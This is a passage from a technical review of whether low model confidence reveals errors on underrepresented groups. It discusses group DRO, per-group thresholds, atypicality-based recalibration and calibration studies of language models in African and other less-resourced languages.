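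The proposed remedy, Reckoner, uses uncertain cases to correct a model that has learned from confident ones. A logistic regression first divides the training data at a confidence of 0.6, and Reckoner uses each part to initialize a separate small neural network. It then adds noise to the inputs, adjusting the noise pattern during training, to make the networks rely on fewer features. The low-confidence network trains briefly on labels predicted by the high-confidence network instead of the recorded labels. Reckoner averages the weights of the two networks, resets the low-confidence network to its initial weights, and continues training the high-confidence network on the recorded labels. The high-confidence network makes the final predictions.

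Ni and colleagues averaged the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Reckoner reduced this average gap to 17.5 points on COMPAS, versus 20.3 for the best rival method, and to 5.8 points on New Adult, versus 10.3. On CelebA, where the task was to predict attractiveness ratings, one rival had a smaller average gap and higher accuracy than Reckoner.

The low-confidence network may not be responsible for these gains. When Ni and colleagues removed it and kept only the noise, the gap on New Adult fell further, to 4.8 points, and accuracy rose slightly. On COMPAS, removing it increased the gap by only half a point, less than the variation between runs. On CelebA, the gap shrank a little and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The evidence that uncertain cases carry fairer information is therefore weak.

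### Confident agreement with biased labels

Skin disease provides a more direct example of a model learning a pattern in its labels. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied SkinCon, clinical photographs labeled for visible signs such as erythema, or redness. Redness is harder to see on dark skin. Among images of the same disease, the odds of an erythema label on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. If half of the light-skin images of a disease had the label, about 15% of the dark-skin images would have it.

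A model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25, even though skin tone was not an input. Li and colleagues then looked for possible omissions, meaning images that have no erythema label but have a dermatologist's caption that mentions redness. The model's uncertainty ranked these images no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Ranking the images only by how often their disease has the label, without using the photographs, gave an AUROC of 0.72.

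A standard label-error detector, which compares a model's predictions with the labels, tended to reinforce the pattern. It flagged "no erythema" labels about half as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "erythema" labels three to four times as often. Acting on these flags would have disproportionately removed erythema labels from dark-skin images.

Li and colleagues could not confirm that the missing labels are mistakes. The dermatologists wrote their captions from the same photographs and may have missed the same signs, and only 242 of the 2,217 images in the main analysis show dark skin. If the labels are wrong, comparing error rates by skin tone would not reveal the problem either, because a model that agreed with a wrong label would be counted as correct.

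### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

Jones and colleagues used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BERT, which date from the second half of the 2010s. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine related problems with newer models or methods, but none repeats the original abstention experiments.

The closest study is *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026). Instead of abstaining, its models output a set of possible labels and can express uncertainty by including more than one. A single threshold for all images was meant to ensure that 90% of the sets contained the right label. On Waterbirds, with image features from CLIP, 89% of all sets contained it, but only 51% of the sets for waterbirds on land did. The sets for that group averaged 1.08 labels, compared with 0.98 overall, so their size gave little warning that the right label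 was often missing.

The size of the problem depended on the pretrained network. With features from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, 82% of the worst group's sets contained the right label. Octadion and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of fixed features in this comparison, so the results may differ for fully trained models. Like Jones and colleagues, they attribute the failure to applying a single threshold to groups whose scores have different distributions.

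Confident errors also appear on data without a deliberate shortcut. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on skin lesion images from 18 sources. Overall, low confidence helped identify errors. With an ensemble, setting aside the least certain 20% of cases reduced the error rate from 7.4% on all cases to 2.5% on the rest. By these figures, the set-aside cases contained nearly three quarters of all the errors.

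The remaining errors were different. Koole and colleagues ranked images by how many of the other methods misclassified them. Uncertainty generally increased with difficulty, but it dipped for the images that all the other methods got wrong, where overconfidence was greatest. They also noticed that benign lesions with very confident predictions almost always had a clinician's measurement marker in the picture. The models may have learned to associate markers with benign lesions, even though clinicians measure lesions that concern them.

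The same study shows how confidence can mislead an evaluator comparing skin tones. Predictions were more confident for darker skin, but the test set had almost no malignant lesions from people with the darkest skin type and only three to six for each of the next two darkest types. The higher confidence reflected the lack of difficult cases, so it does not indicate whether the models would detect cancer equally well on dark skin.

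*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. It used a single confidence threshold intended to keep the error rate on answered questions below 10%. When the mix of question groups changed between setting the threshold and testing, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. The groups were topics and levels of difficulty, so the result supports the general concern about a single threshold but doesn't show that any demographic group is worse off.

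A threshold can also affect demographic groups almost equally. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. With the threshold set to abstain on 20% of predictions, the models abstained on 19–22% for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. Rates varied more by age, from 15–18% for younger year groups to 22–29% for older ones. Equal abstention rates do not imply equal reliability. In the example with normal margins, the model abstains equally often on the groups with means of −0.25 and 0.25, but abstention makes its answers less accurate for the first group and more accurate for the second.

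## Do fairer training or better uncertainty estimates restore the warning?

When a model applies the majority's rule to a minority group and makes errors with high confidence, checking for low-confidence predictions won't find those errors. Some proposed fixes change the training so that the model makes fewer of them, while others leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards.

### Training on the worst group's loss

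Where ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the highest average loss of any group:

L(θ) = max over groups g of (average loss on group g with parameters θ)

A group of 50 can therefore influence the model as much as a group of 5,000.

In the lending example, a model that could not tell the two groups apart gave everyone a 94% probability of repaying. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the average loss is about 0.20 for the large group and 2.6 for the small one. Group DRO would lower the probability to 50%, where the two losses are equal at 0.69. This removes the confident errors, but the model now has minimal confidence in its predictions for everyone, so low confidence does not single out the small group. Group DRO works much better if the records include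 a variable that distinguishes the groups, because the model can then predict 95% for the large group and 10% for the small one, which lowers the higher of the two losses to about 0.33.

Jones and colleagues trained group DRO models on the five data sets where they had found that abstention often failed the worst group. Accuracy on the worst group now rose consistently as the models abstained more, and about as fast as in the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The group DRO objective only concerns losses and does not guarantee this result. But in these experiments, the worst group's signed margins came to resemble those of the whole population, so a single threshold worked similarly for both.

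A few of the other groups were exceptions. In MultiNLI, accuracy fell for two groups when the models answered about 20% of all cases, but by then they answered fewer than 1% of the cases in those groups. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 examples from these groups with the most confident predictions and found that 17 were mislabeled. In CivilComments, accuracy improved only slowly for two groups, and this anomaly disappeared when the researchers removed comments on which annotators were closely divided.

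### Three medical tests

Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, compared ordinary training with group DRO and with balancing, which discards examples from the larger group until both groups have the same number. They ran three networks 20 times each with dropout and calculated each prediction's uncertainty from the 60 outputs. They then removed every prediction with uncertainty above a threshold τ and measured the gap between the groups on the rest:

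gap(τ) = |performance on group A below τ − performance on group B below τ|

If high uncertainty marks the model's errors on the worse-served group, the gap between groups should shrink as a lower τ removes more predictions, and overall performance should not fall. A growing gap suggests that the model makes more confident errors about one group.

The first task was to classify skin lesions into eight diagnoses, with patients divided at age 60. The second was to outline brain tumours on scans, which were divided by tumour size. Its performance measure is the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines and is 100 when they match exactly. The third was to predict two clinical scores used in Alzheimer's disease, ADAS-13 and MMSE, from brain scans, with patients divided at age 70. Its performance measure is the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

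| Task and measure | Training | Training examples | Initial gap | Gap as uncertain cases are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, accuracy | Ordinary | 7,938 older, 10,912 younger | 1.91 | Shrinks |
| | Balanced | 4,166 each | 0.60 | Grows |
| | Group DRO | As ordinary | 1.17 | Grows slightly |
| Brain tumours, Dice score for whole tumour | Ordinary | 168 large, 30 small | 3.35 | Shrinks |
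| | Balanced | 30 each | 1.12 | Grows |
| | Group DRO | As ordinary | 3.55 | Shrinks |
| ADAS-13, error | Ordinary | 163 younger, 440 older | 1.50 | Does not shrink |
| | Balanced | 163 each | 1.73 | Grows |
| | Group DRO | As ordinary | 1.02 | Shrinks |
| MMSE, error | Ordinary | 163 younger, 440 older | 0.16 | Shrinks |
| | Balanced | 163 each | 0.16 | Grows |
| | Group DRO | As ordinary | 0.05 | Shrinks |

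Balancing fails the test in all four comparisons, even where it narrows the initial gap. The loss of data may be one reason, since the balanced models trained on only 44% of the skin images, 30% of the tumour scans and 54% of the Alzheimer's scans. Mehta and colleagues did not train a model on an equally small but unbalanced sample, so it is unclear whether the equal proportions or the missing data made the uncertainty estimates less useful.

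The overall skin-lesion gaps are small. With 1,985 test images per age group, the standard error of a gap is about 1.3 percentage points, so even the ordinary model's gap of 1.91 points could be due to chance. The gap is much clearer for melanoma, where the ordinary model recognised 75% of cases in older patients and 65% in younger ones. Younger patients had more training images overall but fewer of melanoma (1,161 compared with 1,835). The melanoma gap also shrank as Mehta and colleagues removed uncertain cases, so low confidence did give some warning.

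Balancing reduced the melanoma gap to 0.7 points by discarding pictures of ordinary moles, without adding any images of melanoma. Among younger patients, the training data went from about seven moles per melanoma to 1.4. The model then recognised 74% of their melanomas but correctly classified 80% of their moles, down from 91%.

With group DRO, the melanoma gap was 11.7 points, slightly larger than the ordinary model's 10.5. Group DRO protects only groups defined in advance. Here they were defined by age alone, and a model can have a low average loss on younger patients while missing many of their melanomas. Jones and colleagues defined groups by both label and attribute, which here would have made younger patients with melanoma a separate group. This may be one reason group DRO worked more reliably in their experiments.

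For brain tumours, balancing narrowed the gap by making the model worse for both groups. The Dice score for the whole tumour fell from 90 to 82 for large tumours and from 87 to 83 for small ones. The largest gap was in outlining the part of the tumour that absorbs contrast dye, and it remained between 23 and 26 points in all the models. These results come from only 20 test scans per group. The groups are also based on the size of the true outline, which is part of the right answer, so they have the same limitation as the groups in Waterbirds.

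Group DRO did best on the Alzheimer's scores. Patients under 70 were the smaller group, and the ordinary model made larger errors for them on both scores. Group DRO reduced the average ADAS-13 error for these patients from 9.68 to 9.12, and the remaining gap between the age groups shrank further as uncertain cases were removed.

A shrinking gap between two groups' error rates is weaker evidence than it seems, because gaps tend to shrink whenever both groups approach perfect accuracy. Suppose removing uncertain cases cuts the error rate from 20% to 5% in one group and from 30% to 12% in another. The gap falls from 10 points to 7, so the model passes a test that checks only whether the gap shrinks. But the second group's error rate was 1.5 times the first group's before the removal and is 2.4 times the first group's afterwards.

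### A separate threshold for each group

Another repair is to keep the model and change the threshold. Octadion and colleagues, whose models output sets of possible labels, replaced the single threshold with one for each group. They calculated each threshold from calibration data (held-out examples with known labels and groups) so that about 90% of the group's sets would contain the right label.

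On Waterbirds with CLIP features, giving each group its own threshold raised the share of prediction sets containing the right label from 51% to 85% for the worst group, without retraining the model. Separate thresholds also made the choice of training method matter much less in all eight combinations of data set and pretrained network. The worst group's share differed between training methods by up to 36 percentage points with a single threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

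Better training could sometimes achieve the same result. When Octadion and colleagues retrained the last layer on group-balanced data, 85% of the worst group's prediction sets contained the right label, even with a single threshold. Both methods used group labels, one during training and the other during calibration. The worst group on CelebA made up 47.5% of the calibration data, so only the Waterbirds results concern a small group.

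A photograph's group in Waterbirds depends on both the bird and the background. The bird in a new photograph is unknown, so the method tests each possible label in turn. For a photograph taken on land, it compares the score for "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the score for "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land. This requires knowing the background or predicting it from the image.

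The model tends to give waterbirds on land a low probability of being waterbirds, so the threshold for that group has to be lenient. The same threshold applies to landbirds on land, so some of those photographs will get "waterbird" as a second possible label. The sets give a better warning for the minority group but also produce false alarms about the majority.

### Measuring how rare an input is

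Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a repair that needs no group labels. Alongside confidence, they measure an input's atypicality, or how unlike the training data it is:

a(x) = −max over classes c of log P(x | c)

P(x | c) is the estimated probability density of input x within class c. The estimate comes from running the training data through the network, recording the features in its second-to-last layer, and fitting a normal distribution to each class's features. Each class has its own centre, but all classes share the same spread. An input is highly atypical if its features are far from every class's centre. An evaluator can calculate atypicality for a new case without knowing the right answer.

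Checking how atypical an input is can reveal predictions that a confidence-based audit would skip. When a model makes a low-confidence prediction on a typical input, the input is probably ambiguous, such as a picture that fits two classes. A high-confidence prediction on a rare input deserves more suspicion, because the model is extrapolating beyond most of its training data.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that predictions about rarer inputs were less accurate and more overconfident, even among predictions with similar confidence. They also proved that in a simple logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, overconfidence grows as inputs become less typical. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten ranges of confidence.

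| Model and data | Most typical fifth of inputs, uncorrected | Rarest fifth, uncorrected | Rarest fifth, temperature scaling | Rarest fifth, atypicality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 0.005 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.371 | 0.105 | 0.109 |

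Temperature scaling is a standard correction that divides every log-probability by the same number and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Atypicality-aware recalibration uses a multiplier that depends on how rare the input is and adds a correction for each class:

log p_new(y) = φ(a) log p(y) + S_y + constant

Here φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a², S_y is the correction for class y, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the three coefficients and the class corrections on examples with known answers. The method usually worked better than temperature scaling for the rarest inputs, but not on CIFAR-100.

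In a two-class problem, suppose the class corrections are zero and φ is 1 for a typical input and 0.5 for a rare one. A typical prediction with 0.90 confidence stays at 0.90, while a rare one with 0.95 confidence drops to 0.81. The rare case now comes first in a review of the least confident predictions. Temperature scaling cannot do this, because with two classes it doesn't change the order of predictions by confidence.

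### Results across skin tones

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested atypicality-aware recalibration on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of clinical photographs of skin conditions with annotated skin tones. They compared it with temperature scaling and with a version of temperature scaling that fitted a separate temperature for each skin-tone group. Atypicality-aware recalibration did not use skin tone, but its accuracy was at least 69% in every group, while the other two methods reached at most 63% in any group. Its highest calibration error in any group was 0.072, close to the other methods' lowest, 0.062.

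Separate temperatures for each group gave almost the same results as a single temperature. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that some groups had too few calibration images. There were 1,950 for the lightest skin tones, 555 for the darkest and 131 for unknown skin tones. Rafe and Das found a similar problem when they set separate thresholds for small groups in their survey data.

The accuracy gain is weaker evidence for atypicality than it appears. Changing a positive multiplier doesn't change which class has the highest probability, so only the class corrections can change the model's answers, and neither of the other methods had them. A comparison with class corrections but no measure of rarity would show how much atypicality contributed. Accuracy and calibration also don't measure whether the new confidence is better at ranking wrong answers below right ones within each skin-tone group.

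Atypicality is also likely to miss errors caused by a shortcut. If a network's features mostly represent the background, a waterbird on land will have features close to the centre of the "landbird" class. The formula uses whichever class fits best, so the photograph will look typical. The method is better suited to members of small groups that look unlike anything in the training data than to those the model mistakes for ordinary members of another class.

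### Larger ensembles, uneven benefits

Ensembles are a natural candidate for a better uncertainty estimate. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found no single best method, but ensembles were consistently among the best at abstaining on likely errors, recognising unfamiliar inputs and choosing which examples to label next. However, a method that performs well on average can still fail for a small group, and disagreement among an ensemble's members does not detect errors they all share.

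Ensembles can improve accuracy for every group and still widen the gap between groups. If accuracy rises from 80% to 88% for one group and from 70% to 72% for another, both groups benefit but the gap grows from 10 points to 16. Two apparently conflicting findings can therefore both be true. Schweighofer and colleagues used standard measures of the difference between groups and found that ensembles can worsen group fairness, while an earlier study looked at changes in each group's accuracy and found only benefits.

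*OxEnsemble* (2025) tries to prevent this by enforcing a fairness requirement on every member of the ensemble. It proves that, under a condition called competence, the ensemble catches at least as large a share of a group's positive cases as its average member does. The condition has to hold for that group's positive cases, and it can fail where the group most needs help. For example, if three models make independent errors and each catches 40% of a group's positive cases, their majority vote catches only about 35%.

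### Which repairs need group labels?

| Repair | In the training data | In the validation or calibration data | For new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO or balancing | Yes | Usually, to choose settings | No |
| Separate thresholds for each group | No | Yes | Yes, or a prediction of the group |
| Ordinary ensemble | No | No | No |
| Atypicality-aware recalibration | No | No, but it needs right answers | No |

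For groups that combine a label with an attribute, as in Waterbirds, separate thresholds need only the attribute for new cases.

Of the repairs, group DRO and separate thresholds have the strongest evidence of helping a badly served group, and both use group labels. An evaluator without these labels could still ask a developer for a model trained with group DRO, or add an atypicality score to an existing model. But checking whether either works for a particular group requires a test set with labels for that group. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recalibrated their model without skin-tone labels, but they needed those labels to find that every group had benefited.

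## Do language models know when they are weak in a less-resourced language?

Languages make good test groups. An evaluator can usually tell what language a text is in without demographic records. Some languages have far less text on the web than others, so their speakers are underrepresented in the training data. Researchers can also use translation to ask a model the same question in every language, which keeps the cases nearly constant across groups. Comparisons by race, sex or scanner type could not do this.

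The most detailed study of confidence in less-resourced languages, by Grimbly, appeared in November 2026. Grimbly tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya) in English and 16 African languages, using five multiple-choice benchmarks. The main benchmark, AfriMMLU, has 500 exam questions that professionals translated from English, covering five subjects. Three models tuned for African languages did no better than guessing even in English, so Grimbly left them out of the analysis.

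### Three signals of confidence

Token probability is the probability a model gives to one option letter, divided by the total it gives to all the option letters. If A, B, C and D get 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 and the remaining 0.20 goes to other words, the confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Verbalised confidence is a percentage the model writes next to its answer. For self-consistency, Grimbly sampled ten answers per question, with some randomness, and took the share that matched the most common answer.

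All three signals were weaker in the African languages than in English. On AfriMMLU, token probability had an AUROC of 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English across seven models. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 and 0.71, so in the African languages a stated percentage was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong. Self-consistency can be measured without access to the model's probabilities, but quadrupling the number of samples raised its AUROC by at most 0.024 in the three models tested.

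Verbalised confidence was also worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages, with a calibration error of 0.56 compared with 0.43. In English, both had an error of 0.23. Asking for a percentage can change the answer as well as the confidence. The two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of the African-language questions.

### Is average confidence lower?

Whether low-confidence predictions fall on these languages depends first on how confident models are when answering in them. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error, because the calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Average confidence equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The table gives this upper limit for AfriMMLU, with confidence measured by token probability.

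| Model | Accuracy, English / African | Highest possible average confidence, English / African | AUROC, English / African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.69 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 / 0.34 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 / 0.33 | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.79 / 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.94 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.63 |
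| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.82 / 0.39 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.94 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.63 |

If the true averages are close to these limits, average confidence fell about 15 points, from 0.93 to 0.78, while accuracy fell 34 points. African-language questions would then receive more low-confidence predictions than English ones, but far fewer than the models' accuracy would justify.

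Some models may instead be underconfident in languages other than English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model families on exam questions in 15 languages. A Llama 3 model was well calibrated in English but underconfident in the other languages, where its confidence averaged 36% and its accuracy was about 43%. An Aya model was overconfident both in English and in the other languages, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of about 49%. The Llama result seems to conflict with Grimbly's, but the two studies may not measure quite the same thing. Grimbly divides an option's probability by the total for all the option letters. In at least part of their analysis, Zhou and colleagues divide by the total for the whole vocabulary, so any probability that goes to other words lowers the confidence.

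English had the higher AUROC in all eight families, by 6 to 16 points. On a reading test in 122 languages, the Llama model's AUROC also tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of the web (rank correlation 0.66).

### How much could a model answer at its English error rate?

Grimbly measures the practical effect with coverage-to-match-risk. Take the model's error rate when it answers every English question. Then rank its answers in another language from most to least confident and find the largest share it could give without exceeding that error rate:

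C2MR = max {κ : r(κ) ≤ r_English}

Here κ is the share of questions answered and r(κ) is the error rate on them. By definition the value for English is 1.

Qwen2.5-32B, for example, is wrong about 18% of the English questions and 61% of the African-language ones. To keep its error rate on the African-language questions within 18%, it could answer only 7% of them, or about 35 of the 500. If its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer 48% of them within the same limit, giving all 195 right answers and 43 wrong ones.

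Across the seven models, coverage-to-match-risk was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%), compared with 51% for a perfect ranking of the same answers. Low accuracy therefore rules out about half of the questions, and poor ranking rules out most of the rest. The English standard isn't strict, since the models got 31% of the English questions wrong on average. Swahili had the highest coverage, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%. These figures are optimistic because Grimbly chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right.

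Recalibration that keeps the order of the answers cannot raise this coverage or change AUROC, because the most confident 10% are still the same answers, with the same number wrong. Grimbly confirmed this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. It reduced the calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 and left coverage at 7.5% on the test half of the data.

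Raising coverage requires a signal that orders the answers differently, and Zhou and colleagues found a possible one inside the network. They calculated the probability of the model's final answer at each layer, then averaged the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the last one for a given language. This raised the average AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73 for the Llama model and from 0.65 to 0.79 for a 70-billion-parameter version, but made no difference for Aya. They chose the layers using questions with known answers in each language, and such questions may be scarce for the languages that most need the correction.

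### Harder questions or worse confidence?

A lower AUROC in a language does not prove that confidence works less well there. Confidence is useful partly because it separates easy questions from hard ones, and almost every question may be hard for a model in a language it handles badly.

Suppose half of a set of English questions are easy for a model and half are hard. It answers the easy half with 0.95 confidence and gets 95% right, and answers the hard half with 0.70 confidence and gets 40% right. The AUROC over all the questions is 0.81, because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong ones are to hard questions. On the hard half alone, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. If all the questions were hard for the model in Yoruba, its AUROC there would also be 0.5, which is far below the AUROC for all the English questions but equal to the AUROC for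 the hard ones.

Grimbly made both kinds of comparison on AfriMMLU, measuring a question's difficulty by how many of 5,226 older models got it wrong in English and, separately, by how often the other models in the study did.

| English questions used in the comparison | African minus English AUROC, difficulty from older models | African minus English AUROC, difficulty from the study's other models |
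|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy falls to the African level | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| All questions, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.19 | −0.16 |

For the last row, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten equal groups by their difficulty in English, calculated the AUROC within each group for both sets of languages, and averaged the ten results. Between 54% and 91% of the original gap remains, depending on the measure of difficulty and how the groups are weighted.

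Restricting English to its hardest questions nearly removes the gap because confidence is a poor guide to correctness on those questions in English too. On the tenth of English questions that the older models most often got wrong, the AUROC is only 0.54. This comparison alone would obscure that confidence is useful for most English questions but not for most African-language ones.

A question that is easy in English may be hard in Wolof, so the comparison at equal English difficulty doesn't show that confidence is worse for equally hard questions. Across questions, accuracy in English and accuracy in the African languages had a correlation of only 0.35. In the four groups that were easiest in English, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages. The difference in AUROC was largest where the difference in accuracy was largest, and was close to zero where the accuracies were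 equal. Neither comparison shows whether the difference in AUROC comes from the model's confidence or from the difficulty of the questions.

The cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for finding errors, since low confidence is a poor guide to errors whatever the cause. Machine translation of the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty, so part of the problem seems to be reading the African language. Larger models did not narrow the gap. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

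### Newer models, language by language

The models in these studies are small or a few generations old. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 recent models with 26 to 57 billion parameters, most of them built on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8. These are decision models, which return a probability for each option so that software can act on an answer whose probability is above a threshold. The table shows how accuracy and average confidence changed when the same items appeared in another language instead of English. The last column gives the accuracy of accepted answers at the threshold that yields 95% accuracy in English.

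| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in average confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −1.4 | 93.3% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
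| Average of all 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Average confidence was lower in every other language than in English, but it fell only about half as much as accuracy. Still, the five languages with the largest drops in accuracy also had the five largest drops in confidence, so an evaluator could have identified them from confidence alone. This comparison requires the same items in every language. In ordinary use, people ask different things in different languages, so a 5-point difference in confidence could be due to the questions rather than the language.

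Confidence also ranked answers nearly as well outside English, with an average AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.89 in English. In Tamil it fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Restoring 95% accuracy with a separate threshold for each language would leave coverage at 85% in English and 60% in Tamil. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than Grimbly found. The newer models, the tasks and the choice of languages may all contribute to the difference.

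How weak a model is in a language also depends on the pretrained model it was built on. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. A language's overall share of web text is therefore no substitute for testing the particular model.

The averages probably understate the problem, because Du and colleagues used a language model to translate about a fifth of the non-English items. On a reading test, accuracy in Tamil fell by 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with machine translations. The averages also combine tasks with different results. On safety tasks, such as recognising toxic text, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average and confidence by only 1.3. In Swahili, confidence on these tasks fell almost 12 points less than accuracy.

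### One threshold for 51 languages

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models from three companies, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. They gave the models 1,000 short voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models had to choose which of 59 things the user wanted, such as setting an alarm. An answer counted as low-confidence if its probability was below 0.9.

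Their figures for coverage, accuracy and error are enough to work out approximately what share of each language's errors was in the low-confidence region.

| Service | Low-confidence answers, English / Swahili | Share of errors that were low-confidence, English / Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 41% / 64% | 86% / 94% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 25% / 59% | 78% / 92% |
| Perplexity Decider | 22% / 52% | 77% / 94% |

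Swahili requests received low-confidence answers much more often than English ones, and those answers contained nearly all of the errors. Swahili would account for most of the low-confidence answers only if it were already common among the requests. If a tenth of the requests to gpt-6-luna were in Swahili and the rest in English, Swahili would account for about 15% of the low-confidence answers, an enrichment of 1.5.

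An evaluator would hope for roughly this result, although about half of the low-confidence Swahili answers were right. Lower accuracy does not fully explain the lower confidence. Among requests that a model answered correctly in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. Translation errors do not fully explain it either. Yao and colleagues also tested 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, along with human translations into English, and the English versions still cleared the threshold more often, by 25 to 33 points.

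A calibration check can miss this difference completely. For gpt-6-luna, the calibration error in every language was within 1.8 points of the error in English, but the share of answers above the threshold was up to 32 points lower than in English. A model that is less accurate in a language has to be less confident there to stay calibrated.

The encouraging result for errors may not extend beyond simple requests. When gpt-6-luna judged whether one sentence follows from another, as many as 29% of its answers above the threshold were wrong in Urdu, the worst language. Du and colleagues similarly found that accuracy fell sharply on this kind of judgement but hardly at all on identifying a text's topic. The AfriMMLU exam questions are also much harder than recognising a request for the time. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so it is still unclear how well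 those models' confidence works in less-resourced languages.

### What people say when they are unsure

Many users see only a model's words, and languages differ in how their speakers express doubt. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o exam questions in five languages and prompted it to express certainty or doubt in each answer. Native speakers rated the confidence of these expressions as weak, moderate or strong. Among answers expressing strong confidence, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, and the other three languages also had higher error rates than English.

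The model's expressions of confidence followed the habits of each language more closely than they followed the model's accuracy. GPT-4o used strong expressions of confidence in 80% of its Mandarin answers and weak ones in 59% of its Japanese answers, though it was about equally accurate in both (76% and 77%). An evaluator who collected the hedged answers would therefore have gathered many Japanese answers and few Mandarin ones, without learning in which language the model made more mistakes.

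Speakers of different languages also interpret these expressions differently. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages how likely a model seemed to think its answer was correct. Japanese speakers gave lower figures than others for expressions of high certainty, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures for expressions of low certainty. Using the same conversion from words to numbers for every language would therefore misstate confidence in some of them.

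The same study, from November 2026, compared confidence signals in 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples and then verbal hedges. Stated percentages were the worst, which fits Grimbly's results. When the models had to write their own answers, hedges were slightly better calibrated than token probability, but both had calibration errors of about 0.5.

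Calibration was better in English than in each of the other languages, although the difference from French was not significant. Calibration still varied with language after Terranova and colleagues accounted for accuracy. All seven languages have plenty of text on the web, so a shortage of data may not be the only reason calibration was best in English.

### Confidence without accuracy

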